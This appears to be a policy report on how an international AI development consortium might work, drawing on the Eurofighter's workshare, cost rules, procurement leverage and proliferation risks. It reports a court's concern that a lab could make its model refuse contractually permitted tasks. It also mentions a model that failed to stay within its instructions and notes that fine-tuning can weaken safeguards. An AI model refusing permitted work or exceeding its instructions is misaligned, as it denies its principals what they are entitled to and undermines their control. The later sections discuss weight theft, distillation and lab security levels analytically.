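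Some problems involve the whole aircraft, though, and the consortium manages these worst. The Typhoon is unstable by design, so keeping it in the air depends on the wings, foreplanes and flight-control software working together. The partners therefore set up five joint teams, for avionics, flight control, utility control, structure and weapons integration. Matthews and Al-Saadi report that these teams have too little authority and that each leans towards its host country's interests.

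### What workshare buys and what it costs

The main benefit of workshare is political support. Parliaments have to fund a fighter for decades, and their members can defend the expense more easily if it pays for jobs at home. Germany has more than 120 Eurofighter suppliers, spread across almost all its federal states. Ministers can also quote PwC Strategy&'s estimate that the programme supported an average of 47,300 jobs a year in the four countries in the decade or so to 2023, 18,800 of them in the UK. The figure is probably too high, since PwC used the manufacturer's data and this type of estimate doesn't subtract the jobs that the same money would have supported elsewhere. *Capturing Fortress Europe*, a paper on how the F-35 won foreign buyers, likewise argues that the promise of jobs and technology appealed to the politicians who had to vote for the money.

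The cost is that work goes to firms that would not have won it on merit. Matthews and Al-Saadi give three examples from the Typhoon's early years:

- Britain's General Electric Company offered to develop the flight-control system alone for far less money. Its bid met the technical requirements, but a consortium got the work because the shares had to come out right.
- Firms in three places abroad made parts of the head-up display from British drawings, then sent them to the UK for assembly and testing.
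- Marconi had the experience to build one of the systems itself but had to subcontract some of it to partner countries. When a component failed Marconi's tests, it went back abroad for repair and then through the tests again.

Sharing the work also requires many meetings. In one year the partner companies planned 585 and held 796. Committee meetings often drew up to 60 people, all seeking consensus, and Spain had the same veto as the other partners despite its 13% share. Matthews and Al-Saadi still conclude that the arrangement has run fairly smoothly in the decades since the partners agreed who did what.

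Joint production is also less efficient because countries want their own assembly lines. The National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001) cites consultants' estimates that the unit cost of defence equipment can fall by up to 10% each time output doubles, but that joint programmes achieve only about half the economies of scale of national ones. This loss would not carry over to AI, where copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so the relevant comparison for AI is with development.

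### The square-root rule

A rule of thumb associated with the defence economist Keith Hartley puts a number on the cost of joint development. It holds that the total rises with the square root of the number of partners. If one country could develop an aircraft for C, then n countries together pay

total = C × √n, or C ÷ √n each if they share equally.

If a project would cost one country 10, four partners would pay 20 in total, or 5 each. Nine partners would pay 30, or about 3.3 each. Each new partner makes the project more wasteful but lowers every member's cost, which helps explain why governments keep joining such projects despite complaining about them.

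Matthews and Al-Saadi trace the formula to a French official, Delpeche, who published it in 1976, and they warn that it has no empirical validation. But the National Audit Office found five programmes for which British officials had estimated the cost of both a joint project and a national one. The table compares those estimates with the formula.

| Programme | Partners | Estimated joint cost (national = 100) | Square-root rule |
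|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 |
| Tornado | 3 | 161 | 173 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 |
| Eurofighter | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The match is suspiciously good. These are forecasts from the time of approval, not final costs, and the officials who made them may well have used the rule. The auditors also point out that nobody can check the estimate for a project that never went ahead. Still, the figures show that the UK expected to save money even with the total cost nearly doubled, because its 33% share of Eurofighter development came to about 65% of the cost of going alone.

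In Delpeche's second formula, development time rises with the cube root of the number of partners. Four partners would take 59% longer than one, so a model that one lab could finish in 12 months would take them 19. For AI, this delay would be worse than the extra cost, because rivals would have released several newer models by then.

Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, tested whether more partners make a project less efficient. They found no evidence that the number of partners lengthens development, and a comparison of Airbus with Boeing supported this. They admit that the data were poor, so they could have missed a modest effect. Because they measured efficiency by development time, their result is evidence against the cube-root rule but only indirect evidence about the square-root rule for cost.

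The British auditors surveyed 36 joint programmes that were running an average of 28 months late, and attributed 11 of those months to cooperation. A fourth partner may add little to the delay that two or three have already caused. If so, planners of an AI project should worry less about how many countries join than about how to divide the work among them.

### Taking model development apart

A lab begins by collecting and cleaning data, mostly text. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict that data, has traditionally taken most of the computation. Post-training then uses examples, feedback and practice on tasks to turn the model into a useful assistant. Evaluation tests what the model can do and how it behaves, and serving means running it for users. All of these stages except some of the data work need data centres and a lot of power.

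| Piece of work | Can another firm do it? | What it has to know | If that firm fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Yes for collecting and cleaning; choosing the mixture is harder | What the model needs and which earlier data helped | Bad data can weaken the whole model |
| Pre-training | Yes for the computation; hardly for the design | The model's design, the training settings and the weights | A design error can waste the entire run |
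| Post-training | Yes as a whole; with difficulty in pieces | The weights and a good deal about the pre-training | The model behaves badly, but another team can start again from the pre-trained weights |
| Evaluation | Yes | How to use the model; for deeper tests, its weights and training history | Faults reach the users |
| Serving | Yes | The weights and the software that runs them | Users lose access until another site takes over |
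| Data centres | Yes | Chip numbers, networking and cooling | The project loses time or computing power |
| Power | Yes | How much electricity the site needs and when | One site stops |

The jobs in the lower half of the table look a lot like aircraft work. A power company can supply a data centre without knowing anything about language models. Cloud companies already run models for the labs that made them, and the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra without having helped to build it.

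The step from pre-training to post-training also has a simple interface, because the first team can hand the second a file of weights. Companies already publish model weights openly, and thousands of developers adapt them without speaking to the firm that trained the model. But the file contains everything that pre-training produced, so a lab that hands it over gives its partner a working model, whereas the Spanish factory that ships a wing gives away only that wing and keeps its methods.

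Testing the pieces separately is harder too. There is no test rig for a data set, so the usual way to judge one is to train a small model on it, and the result may not hold for a large one. If the finished model is poor at mathematics, the cause could be the data, the pre-training or the post-training, and three firms under separate contracts would each have a reason to blame the other two. They could settle the matter only by opening their records to each other, which a good interface is supposed to make unnecessary.

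Dividing post-training by skill would also cause problems. One firm might train the model to persist on long tasks, while another trained it to stay within its instructions. OpenAI failed to balance the two in GPT-6.1 Astra even though it did both jobs itself. Two firms could produce the same imbalance even if each met its own target.

### Training across distant sites

The usual argument against splitting a training run between firms is that its chips have to stay synchronised. In ordinary training, each group of chips calculates how the weights should change, and all the groups combine their results before any of them starts the next step. A slow group delays the rest, and the constant exchange needs very fast connections. That favours one huge site, or a few sites with expensive links between them.

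A method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) lets sites communicate less often. Each site gets a full copy of the model and its own portion of the data, then trains alone for many steps before combining its results with the others'. For example, suppose a weight starts at 1.00 everywhere and, after 100 steps, has fallen to 0.90 at a site in Finland and 0.94 at a site in Spain. The changes of 0.10 and 0.06 average 0.08, so simple averaging would give both sites a new value of 0.92, after communicating once instead of 100 times. In practice, DiLoCo feeds the average change into a second optimisation step that also takes account of earlier rounds, which gives better models.

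Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes the waiting as well. Each site sends pieces of its copy of the model to a central synchroniser, which goes ahead once it has received pieces from a minimum number of sites. A site that breaks down misses a few rounds and catches up later. The DeepMind team simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. Run as a single group, the chips did useful work only 40% of the time, even when the system could carry on with fewer chips after a failure. Dividing them into 16 groups raised this to 86%. The failures were simulated, and the team used only thousands of real chips.

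Training a model across distant sites has been tested, but only at a small scale. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Decoupled DiLoCo trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model matched one trained in a single data centre on standard language benchmarks, and the run used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary distributed training. But the model was tiny by frontier standards, since OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in 2020.

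Researchers also disagree a little about how much the method reduces quality. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) cites evidence that DiLoCo can equal or beat ordinary training for the same amount of computation, but it addresses the problem that communicating less makes the sites' results harder to combine well. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) is aimed at training across organisations as well as locations. Its method lets the sites' copies of the model differ slightly after each round, which keeps the chips busier but can make training less stable.

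Training runs for small models can already be divided between sites, and runs for large ones probably can be too. Governments could plausibly put parts of one run in Finland, Spain and Canada. That would divide the computation but leave the design as concentrated as before. The sites can average their weights only if they all train the same model, with the same internal structure and the same way of cutting text into units. If the Spanish partner wants different units because they suit Spanish better, every site has to adopt them. Somebody also has to choose the data mixture, the training settings and when to stop, and those choices largely determine how good the model is.

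DeepMind's method weights each site by the amount of text it has processed multiplied by the amount it processes per step. If two sites both take 10 steps, and one processes 100 units of text and the other 50, their weights are 100 × 10 = 1,000 and 50 × 5 = 250. The smaller site has done a third of the work but gets a fifth of the influence over the average. A treaty that promised its country a third would override the engineers to meet a quota, much as the Eurofighter partners did with the flight-control system. The formula also ignores the quality of the text, so a site with faulty data would count as much as a careful one of the same size.

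Unlike partners building a fighter, every site training a model under DiLoCo holds a full copy of it. This gives thieves more places to steal it from and gives each partner the complete product. If the partners are rival labs and they divide the computation between their own data centres, they share more with each other than the aircraft makers had to. An agency could avoid some of that by using sites that belong to governments or cloud companies and letting one lab's team run the training on all of them.

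### Specialising by stage

Tan and colleagues suggest that the members of their "Airbus for AI" could specialise in pre-training, evaluation, fine-tuning, serving or deployment, according to what each does best. Roles would change as the members' abilities changed, which fits the plan's exclusion of permanent national quotas.

Refusing quotas is the best part of the idea. It would have let the General Electric Company build the flight-control system. It also fits Hartley's recommendation for armed forces in *The Economics of Smart Defense*, that each country do what it can do at the lowest cost. Hartley blames work-sharing and duplicated management for much of the waste in joint projects. But he also expects governments to refuse roles assigned by an alliance, and they might be just as unwilling to accept roles assigned by an AI company.

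Part of the problem is that the stages differ in prestige and in what a firm learns from them. The Typhoon has 42 top-level design responsibilities, which Matthews and Al-Saadi call its technological "crown jewels". BAE Systems holds 22 (52%), although the UK's share of production is about 37%. In AI, the crown jewels would be pre-training and the core of post-training. If firms were chosen on ability alone, this work would probably go to the same one or two every time, and the other countries would be paying for a model that their firms only helped to test and translate.

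Changing roles also makes it harder to build skill. Tan and colleagues point to Airbus, where Britain makes wings and Spain makes tail sections, but those roles have lasted for decades. A firm will spend years getting better at wings if it expects to keep making them, but a lab that might lose the job of evaluation after the next model has less reason to invest in it. A compromise would be to fix roles for two or three generations of models and then review them, though in AI that might still mean only a couple of years.

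Another way to avoid strict quotas is to balance work roughly across several programmes, as OCCAR does. Matthews and Al-Saadi mention that under the agency's early rules, members would act if a country's share of the work on any programme fell below 66% of its share of the cost. A country that paid 20% could therefore expect at least 13.2% of the work. Labs produce models much faster than arms makers produce weapons, so an AI agency could correct an imbalance sooner, provided it had suitable work to give the country that was owed it.

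### Shares that governments could promise

Sites and power are the easiest parts of the work to divide. A parliament could get a data centre in return for its money, and with a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, a late power connection in one country need not delay training in the others. The agency would still have to choose places with enough electricity and good security, so promising every member a site of equal size would be a mistake.

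Chips are harder to share out because few countries make them or the equipment for making them. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could reasonably expect orders, but most other members could not, which limits how much work there is to distribute. If €6 billion of a €10 billion project pays for chips from outside the partnership, €4 billion is left for the members. A country that contributes €2 billion and gets the same 20% share of what is left receives work worth €0.8 billion, or 40% of its contribution, well below OCCAR's 66%. The Eurofighter partners can share a larger portion of the work, since only about 12% of the value of the aircraft's equipment goes to French and American suppliers.

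Evaluation is unusually easy to divide among countries because duplicated testing is useful. Two teams that test the same model independently will find faults that either would have missed alone, whereas a second production line for the same wing is mostly waste. Each country could fund its own testing institute, and a weak institute would do little harm as long as the others were competent and none could block the publication of another's results.

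Local adaptation and serving are also easy to divide by country, because a bad Spanish version wouldn't affect the Japanese one. The central team would have to limit what the local teams may change and test the results, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

One team has to decide each model's architecture, data mixture, training settings and core post-training together, whichever countries its members come from. Governments could second researchers to that team or choose a different lead lab for the next generation. But if they promised one country the architecture and another the post-training, they would be choosing designers by nationality for the part of the work where a mistake affects everything else.

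## A few government buyers and a large commercial market

The Eurofighter's market is close to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, because four governments buy most of the aircraft through NETMA. The governments also have only one supplier for this aircraft, so each side needs the other. But a government can usually put off a purchase for a year or two more easily than a factory can go without work.

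The governments also gain bargaining power by ordering in batches, called tranches. Under the 1998 contract for 620 aircraft, they committed to 148 that year, 236 in 2004 and 112 in 2009. Suppose an idle production line costs the partner firms €300 million a year. If the governments threaten to postpone the next batch by a year, the firms lose less by accepting any price cut below €300 million than by waiting. The governments can also order less than they planned. The three batches came to 496 aircraft, 124 fewer than the firms had expected to build.

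Delay also costs the governments money, because air forces have to keep older aircraft flying and the firms add the cost of restarting the production line to the price of the next batch. The A400M showed that governments may give way when they badly need an aircraft and have no second supplier.

Foreign orders could fill the gaps between batches, but every Typhoon contains parts from all four countries, and each government can block the export of its parts to a particular customer. A partner firm that finds a new customer therefore needs permission from the governments that already buy from it. Germany held up a British sale of 48 more Typhoons to Saudi Arabia for years and dropped its objection only in January 2024.

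Refusing the work altogether is riskier still. Dassault, which makes the Rafale, prospered outside the consortium because the French state bought its aircraft. A company without such a government buyer would probably lose its combat-aircraft business, because its designers would leave and it would struggle to replace them when work on the next fighter began a generation later.

The United States has similar power over its own defence companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) attributes this partly to the government being their main buyer and partly to close regulation. For example, officials grant or refuse security clearances, and government employees work inside contractors' plants to check production.

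### Customers who buy every day

Frontier labs don't depend on occasional large orders. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage, and it also sells subscriptions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. They include over half of the Fortune 500, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

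OpenAI has a much stronger position among consumers. Its ChatGPT had about 80% of the worldwide consumer chatbot market in July 2025, according to figures that Tan and colleagues cite.

Anthropic has published the most detailed recent accounts, because it had to issue a prospectus before listing on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for that quarter and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025. The 2026 figures are unaudited, as is normal for interim results. Nolan points out in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that growth had slowed, but revenue was still 47% higher than in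 the second quarter.

On 31 October Anthropic's annualised run rate, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was $81 billion, or about $222 million a day. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each reportedly worth up to $200 million. Anthropic now takes in that much in less than a day, and even in 2025 the full amount would have been only about 4% of its annual revenue.

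The department may have been the largest single customer for some of these products, but it mattered far less to the labs than NETMA did to the Eurofighter partners. A joint project would need to offer far more money than this before a leading lab had to take its terms seriously.

### What a lab would need in return

A lab that looks only at the money will join a project if

payment ≥ cost of the work + profit forgone elsewhere + value of lost market position.

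For a fighter maker, the second term is close to zero because its factory has little else to build. The third is usually negative because the firm would lose its position by refusing the contract. The governments can therefore get the work done by paying its cost plus a modest profit, but a lab with many other customers needs much more than that.

Suppose a lab has revenue of $65 billion a year, a little less than Anthropic's run rate at the end of September. If it earns a 50% margin and gives up 30% of its sales capacity to work on the project, it would lose $19.5 billion a year in sales and $9.75 billion in profit. The table shows how the lost profit changes under other assumptions.

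| Revenue a year | Margin on lost sales | Sales capacity given up | Profit forgone a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 50% | 30% | $9.75 billion |
| $65 billion | 50% | 10% | $3.25 billion |
| $65 billion | 15% | 30% | $2.9 billion |
| $81 billion | 42% | 30% | $10.2 billion |
| $81 billion | 50% | 30% | $12.2 billion |

The margin is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the third quarter. That is too low for this purpose because it subtracts salaries and research costs that the lab would pay whether or not it joined. If the project repays the cost of the chips it uses, a better measure is revenue minus computing costs. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, which leaves about 42% of revenue. Those costs presumably include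 training as well as serving customers, so the margin on an extra sale is probably higher, and 50% is a reasonable guess.

The calculation also assumes that the lab has no spare chips. That seems realistic for Anthropic, whose filing says that "customer demand exceeds available compute". But a lab that had to turn customers away would start with the least profitable ones, so giving up 30% of its capacity should reduce its profit by less than 30%. It might also take chips from its own research instead of from sales. The loss would then come later, when its next commercial model was worse as a result.

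That delayed loss is part of the third term, the value of market position. Customers who can't get enough capacity from one lab go to another, and some will stay there once they have built their software around the rival's model. Nobody can measure this loss in advance, but Anthropic's market value gives an idea of the scale. The company was worth nearly $1.8 trillion in its first days of trading, according to Mint. If investors concluded that the project would permanently reduce its future profits by 1%, its market value would fall by about $18 billion, almost twice the yearly loss in the first row of the table.

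Several rich governments could afford such sums together, but they would have trouble fitting the money into an ordinary research contract. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, any compensation for lost sales has to come out of the fee. US law caps the fixed fee for research at 15% of the estimated cost, so a fee of $9.75 billion would require a project with an estimated cost of $65 billion. An international agency could write more generous rules, but its auditors would then have to check claims for sales that never took place, which the lab would have an incentive to exaggerate.

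### Airbus also had commercial customers

Airbus shows that a state-backed consortium can work in a commercial market. Much of its public money came as launch aid. Governments lent part of the cost of developing a new airliner, and Airbus repaid them through a charge on each aircraft it sold. If a government lends €1 billion and receives €2 million per aircraft, it gets its money back after 500 sales, ignoring interest. If Airbus sells only 250, the government loses half the loan. Airbus can therefore attempt a risky design without betting its survival on it. The United States complained that the loans were unfair subsidies, and in 2019 the World Trade Organization allowed it to put tariffs on up to $7.5 billion of European goods a year.

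Launch aid could work for an AI lab that has trouble raising money. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November 2026 from its share offering and a private sale of shares to six technology companies. It doesn't need a government loan, and it would have little reason to accept one that required it to share its work with OpenAI.

The Airbus partners were also in a weak position when they joined. They had much less to lose in the airliner market than Boeing did, and the consortium gave them a chance to win business none could have won alone. Mistral is closer to that position than OpenAI is. Its chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France, according to Tan and colleagues. Such a company would forgo little profit by joining and might improve its market position.

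OpenAI might once have accepted a similar offer. Tan and colleagues quote its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the company had sought public funding before turning to private investors, but found no interest. Airbus is therefore good evidence that governments can build a consortium from companies that are behind, but much weaker evidence that the leading labs would join one.

### Paying with chips, power and permits

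Governments can offer things that labs find hard to buy. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill suggests governments could commit to buying a very large number of chips at a future date. That would give Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which makes them, more confidence to expand production. Governments could also commission power plants, waive environmental restrictions, redirect electricity to data centres and relax zoning rules.

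These offers could be worth a lot to a lab that is short of computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic obtained $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which it described as much more expensive than multi-year agreements. If a government could provide the same capacity for 25% less, Anthropic would save $1.25 billion a quarter, or $5 billion a year, about half of the profit forgone in the first example. Paying in kind might also be easier to defend in parliament, since a power plant has other uses if the project fails.

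Governments can also use the same powers as threats. A government that can speed up a data centre permit can also refuse one. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require companies to accept and prioritize its orders. Export controls could limit where a lab sells its models, and a ban on frontier training outside the project would leave a lab with much less to lose by joining.

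Most of these powers belong to the country where the labs and their data centres are. The Dutch government has influence because the Netherlands makes essential equipment for chip factories, and a country with spare electricity can offer sites for data centres. But neither can order an American company to do research for an international agency. Each of Eurofighter's partner governments has authority over the firm that does its share of the work, whereas most members of an AI project would depend on the US government to enforce the project's terms.

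### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US government tried to impose terms on Anthropic, a leading lab, over what the military could do with its model, Claude. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had begun using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted that September on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped all of its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

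In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

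A military customer would normally stop buying from a supplier whose terms it disliked. The designation went much further, requiring every military contractor, supplier and partner to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). This threatened the company's other sales as well as its Pentagon contract of up to $200 million. Its large customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, and many of those companies presumably also sold to the military. The government had much more power over Anthropic through these customers than through its own purchases.

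Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one version in March and struck it down on 27 August. She agreed that the department could choose another supplier, but found that it had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Lin also noted that Hegseth had called Anthropic a security risk only days after proposing to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its technology.

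Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second version by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design its model to refuse tasks the contract allowed.

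Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably hear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The department can therefore exclude Anthropic from its own work for now, but may lose that right on appeal.

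The department could not make Anthropic accept its terms, but it was free to stop using Claude, which Anthropic did not want. Anthropic's revenue kept growing through the dispute, which suggests that it could bear losing the Pentagon as a customer. That growth is weaker evidence about the effect of a broader blacklisting, because Lin's order in March blocked the blacklisting before most of the damage could happen.

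The military also had trouble ending the relationship. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that Claude was deeply embedded in military systems in March and that the Pentagon was still using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Lin noted in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. A buyer that has built its operations around one model can lose bargaining power even if it has other suppliers.

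An international agency would have to settle these terms before it signed a contract. Aircraft makers don't usually reserve the right to choose which targets an air force may attack, but a lab can train a model to refuse certain requests. A demand for "any lawful use" would be harder to interpret with several governments involved, because surveillance that is legal in one country may be illegal in another. The members might have to agree on a list of permitted uses. If a lab rejected the list, the members could hire another but would lose one of the rivals whose skills they had hoped to combine.

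### Training runs beyond a lab's own budget

A lab might join for the chance to build a much better model, even if the payment didn't cover all its losses. MacAskill gives this as one reason to make training runs three or ten times larger, but his main reason is safety. A project far enough ahead of its competitors could slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead.

Researchers would find such a run attractive, and a lab that stayed out would risk competing with a stronger model. But MacAskill's project would own the model. A lab that could not sell it would gain experience and perhaps prestige, while its commercial products fell behind the project's releases. The offer would be much better if the lab could use what it learned in its own models, or had a licence to sell the project's model.

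Governments would also need to spend more than investors already do, which is becoming difficult. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Three times the 12-month figure is about $209 billion, and ten times is $698 billion. These sums overstate the price of a single training run, since Anthropic also needs the computers to serve customers. But a public project on this scale would quickly become one of the largest items in national budgets.

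MacAskill acknowledges this problem. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a run ten times larger would then cost $10 trillion, so he wants governments to start fairly soon. Money alone wouldn't be enough, because chip factories take years to build. If the project bought existing chips instead of paying for new capacity, it would take them from the labs it wanted to recruit and raise the price of the rest.

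The proposal is most convincing for a project that begins early, helps expand the supply of chips and lets the labs use some of what they learn. Without those conditions, the larger run might just give the companies a public competitor to worry about.

### Leaving development to investor-owned companies

Bostrom, a philosopher who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks governments may do better to leave development to the companies. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them. The host government regulates the companies and promises not to seize them or force foreign investors to sell. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

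Bostrom argues that his model may be more acceptable to the people who now run, work for and invest in the labs. They keep their companies and their chance of large profits, and governments don't need to pay for the research. The companies can also use existing law on shares and property, while an international project would have to negotiate new rules. Bostrom thinks present arrangements are already fairly close to his model, which makes it easier to adopt than one that requires several governments to build an institution from scratch.

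Wide ownership is also meant to protect the companies from nationalisation. Bostrom expects politicians and wealthy people who own shares to oppose it because they would lose money. Defence companies protect themselves partly by putting factories in important political districts, but an AI company may employ few people for its size and get blamed for job losses elsewhere. If it makes enormous profits, it could be a tempting target for nationalisation. Shareholders would then have to provide some of the political support that a fighter programme gets from workshare.

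Bostrom thinks his model is fairer than a project owned by the United States alone. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from zero, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly one, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned only by Americans, in equal shares, would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership is slightly more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

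The comparison favours Bostrom's model less if the alternative is an international project. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9% of the world's people. If their citizens owned the project equally, which MacAskill does not propose, the coefficient would be about 0.91, in the middle of Bostrom's range.

Anthropic's share offering put part of Bostrom's model into practice. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. But owning shares brings little control, because the seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes and an independent trust elects four of the seven directors. Bostrom allows for different classes of shares, but ideally wants both voting rights and profits to be widely distributed.

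A government that bought Anthropic shares would therefore get some of the profits but little influence over what the company trains or when it releases a model. It would need regulation or a contract to get that influence. Bostrom's model allows both, including public-private partnerships, so a government could still hire a lab for a particular project. A consortium that leaves the labs independent has some of the same appeal, because investors still own the labs and the labs can still sell to other customers.

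Because its founders have control, Anthropic may also decide whether to join for reasons other than money. As a public benefit corporation, it has a legal duty to balance profit against a public mission. The founders could accept a contract that other shareholders thought paid too little if the founders believed it would make AI development safer. They could also turn down a profitable contract because they objected to how governments would use the model.

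## How easily the product spreads

Governments that fund a weapon together also have to prevent proliferation, its spread to states and groups they would never sell it to. The four Typhoon partners can manage this problem mainly through export permits. For a frontier model, the risk of proliferation could decide whether the project is worth doing, since a single theft could give an adversary everything the members had paid for.

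### What a thief gets

A government whose spy copied every drawing of the Typhoon would still need factories, special alloys, engines, skilled workers and years of test flights before it had one working aircraft. It would then need pilots and a steady supply of spares. Most countries could not do this. The few that could would probably take more than a decade, and by then the partners would be flying a better version.

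A thief could use stolen weights the day they arrive. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours, and the thief could then make more copies for almost nothing. The model would fit in the memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's larger chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. Serving millions of users would take many more servers, but a gang looking for flaws in a bank's software wouldn't need them.

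The size of the file helps the defenders a little. If a lab limits a site's outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same theft takes about 93 days, which gives somebody time to notice. A site that also serves customers would need a higher limit.

### Ways out of a lab

Theft of the weights is only one of the ways in which a model's abilities can spread.

| Route | What the recipient still needs | Can the owner undo it? |
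|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | Suitable chips | No |
| Staff pass on training methods | Chips, data, a skilled team and months of work | No, but methods go out of date |
| A customer trains another model on the answers (distillation) | A model to start from, chips and a great many answers | No, but the lab can close the account early |
| The owner publishes the weights | Suitable chips | No |
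| The owner sells access | An account | Yes, at any time |

The last two rows are both authorised release, but they differ a lot in how much control the owner keeps.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, describes training methods as far harder to contain than model weights. A lab can keep its weights in a few guarded data centres, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of them on, and the report lists 44 ways of getting at them. A consortium of rival labs would make the methods even harder to contain, because its engineers would be explaining them to competitors as part of the job.

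A competitor can distill a model, which means training another model on its answers, without breaking into the lab's systems. In 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, and then less than $100 on computing to train a small open model on them. The new model, Alpaca, behaved much like the original on simple requests. Researchers at Berkeley later found that distilled models copied the original's style better than its knowledge, so distillation is no substitute for having the weights. But a competitor with a strong model of its own can use the answers to fill particular gaps.

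A fighter has no real equivalent of distillation. An air force that buys Typhoons can't produce a second fighter by flying them.

### How well the labs guard their weights

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels for labs, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of the study, reports 38 distinct ways to steal weights. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

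| Level | Attacker | Rough upper limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine work | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority target | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

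A model that several governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars building would almost certainly be a top-priority target, so the project would need SL5, even if a private lab might reasonably accept a lower security level.

The labs' current security levels are hard to determine. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that labs do not state them publicly. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it was not aiming to stop state programmes that specifically targeted it, which suggests a level around SL3. More recent evidence is indirect. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach the top level, which would be unnecessary if American labs had already reached it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only the first revision of the detailed requirements. Probably no lab has reached SL5, but nobody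 has published an assessment that outsiders could check.

### More sites, more chances

A consortium needs security at every site that holds the complete model. If each of n sites has an independent chance p of a theft in a given year, then

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% chance at each site, the results are:

| Sites with the full weights | Chance of a theft in one year | In five years |
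|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 63.6% |

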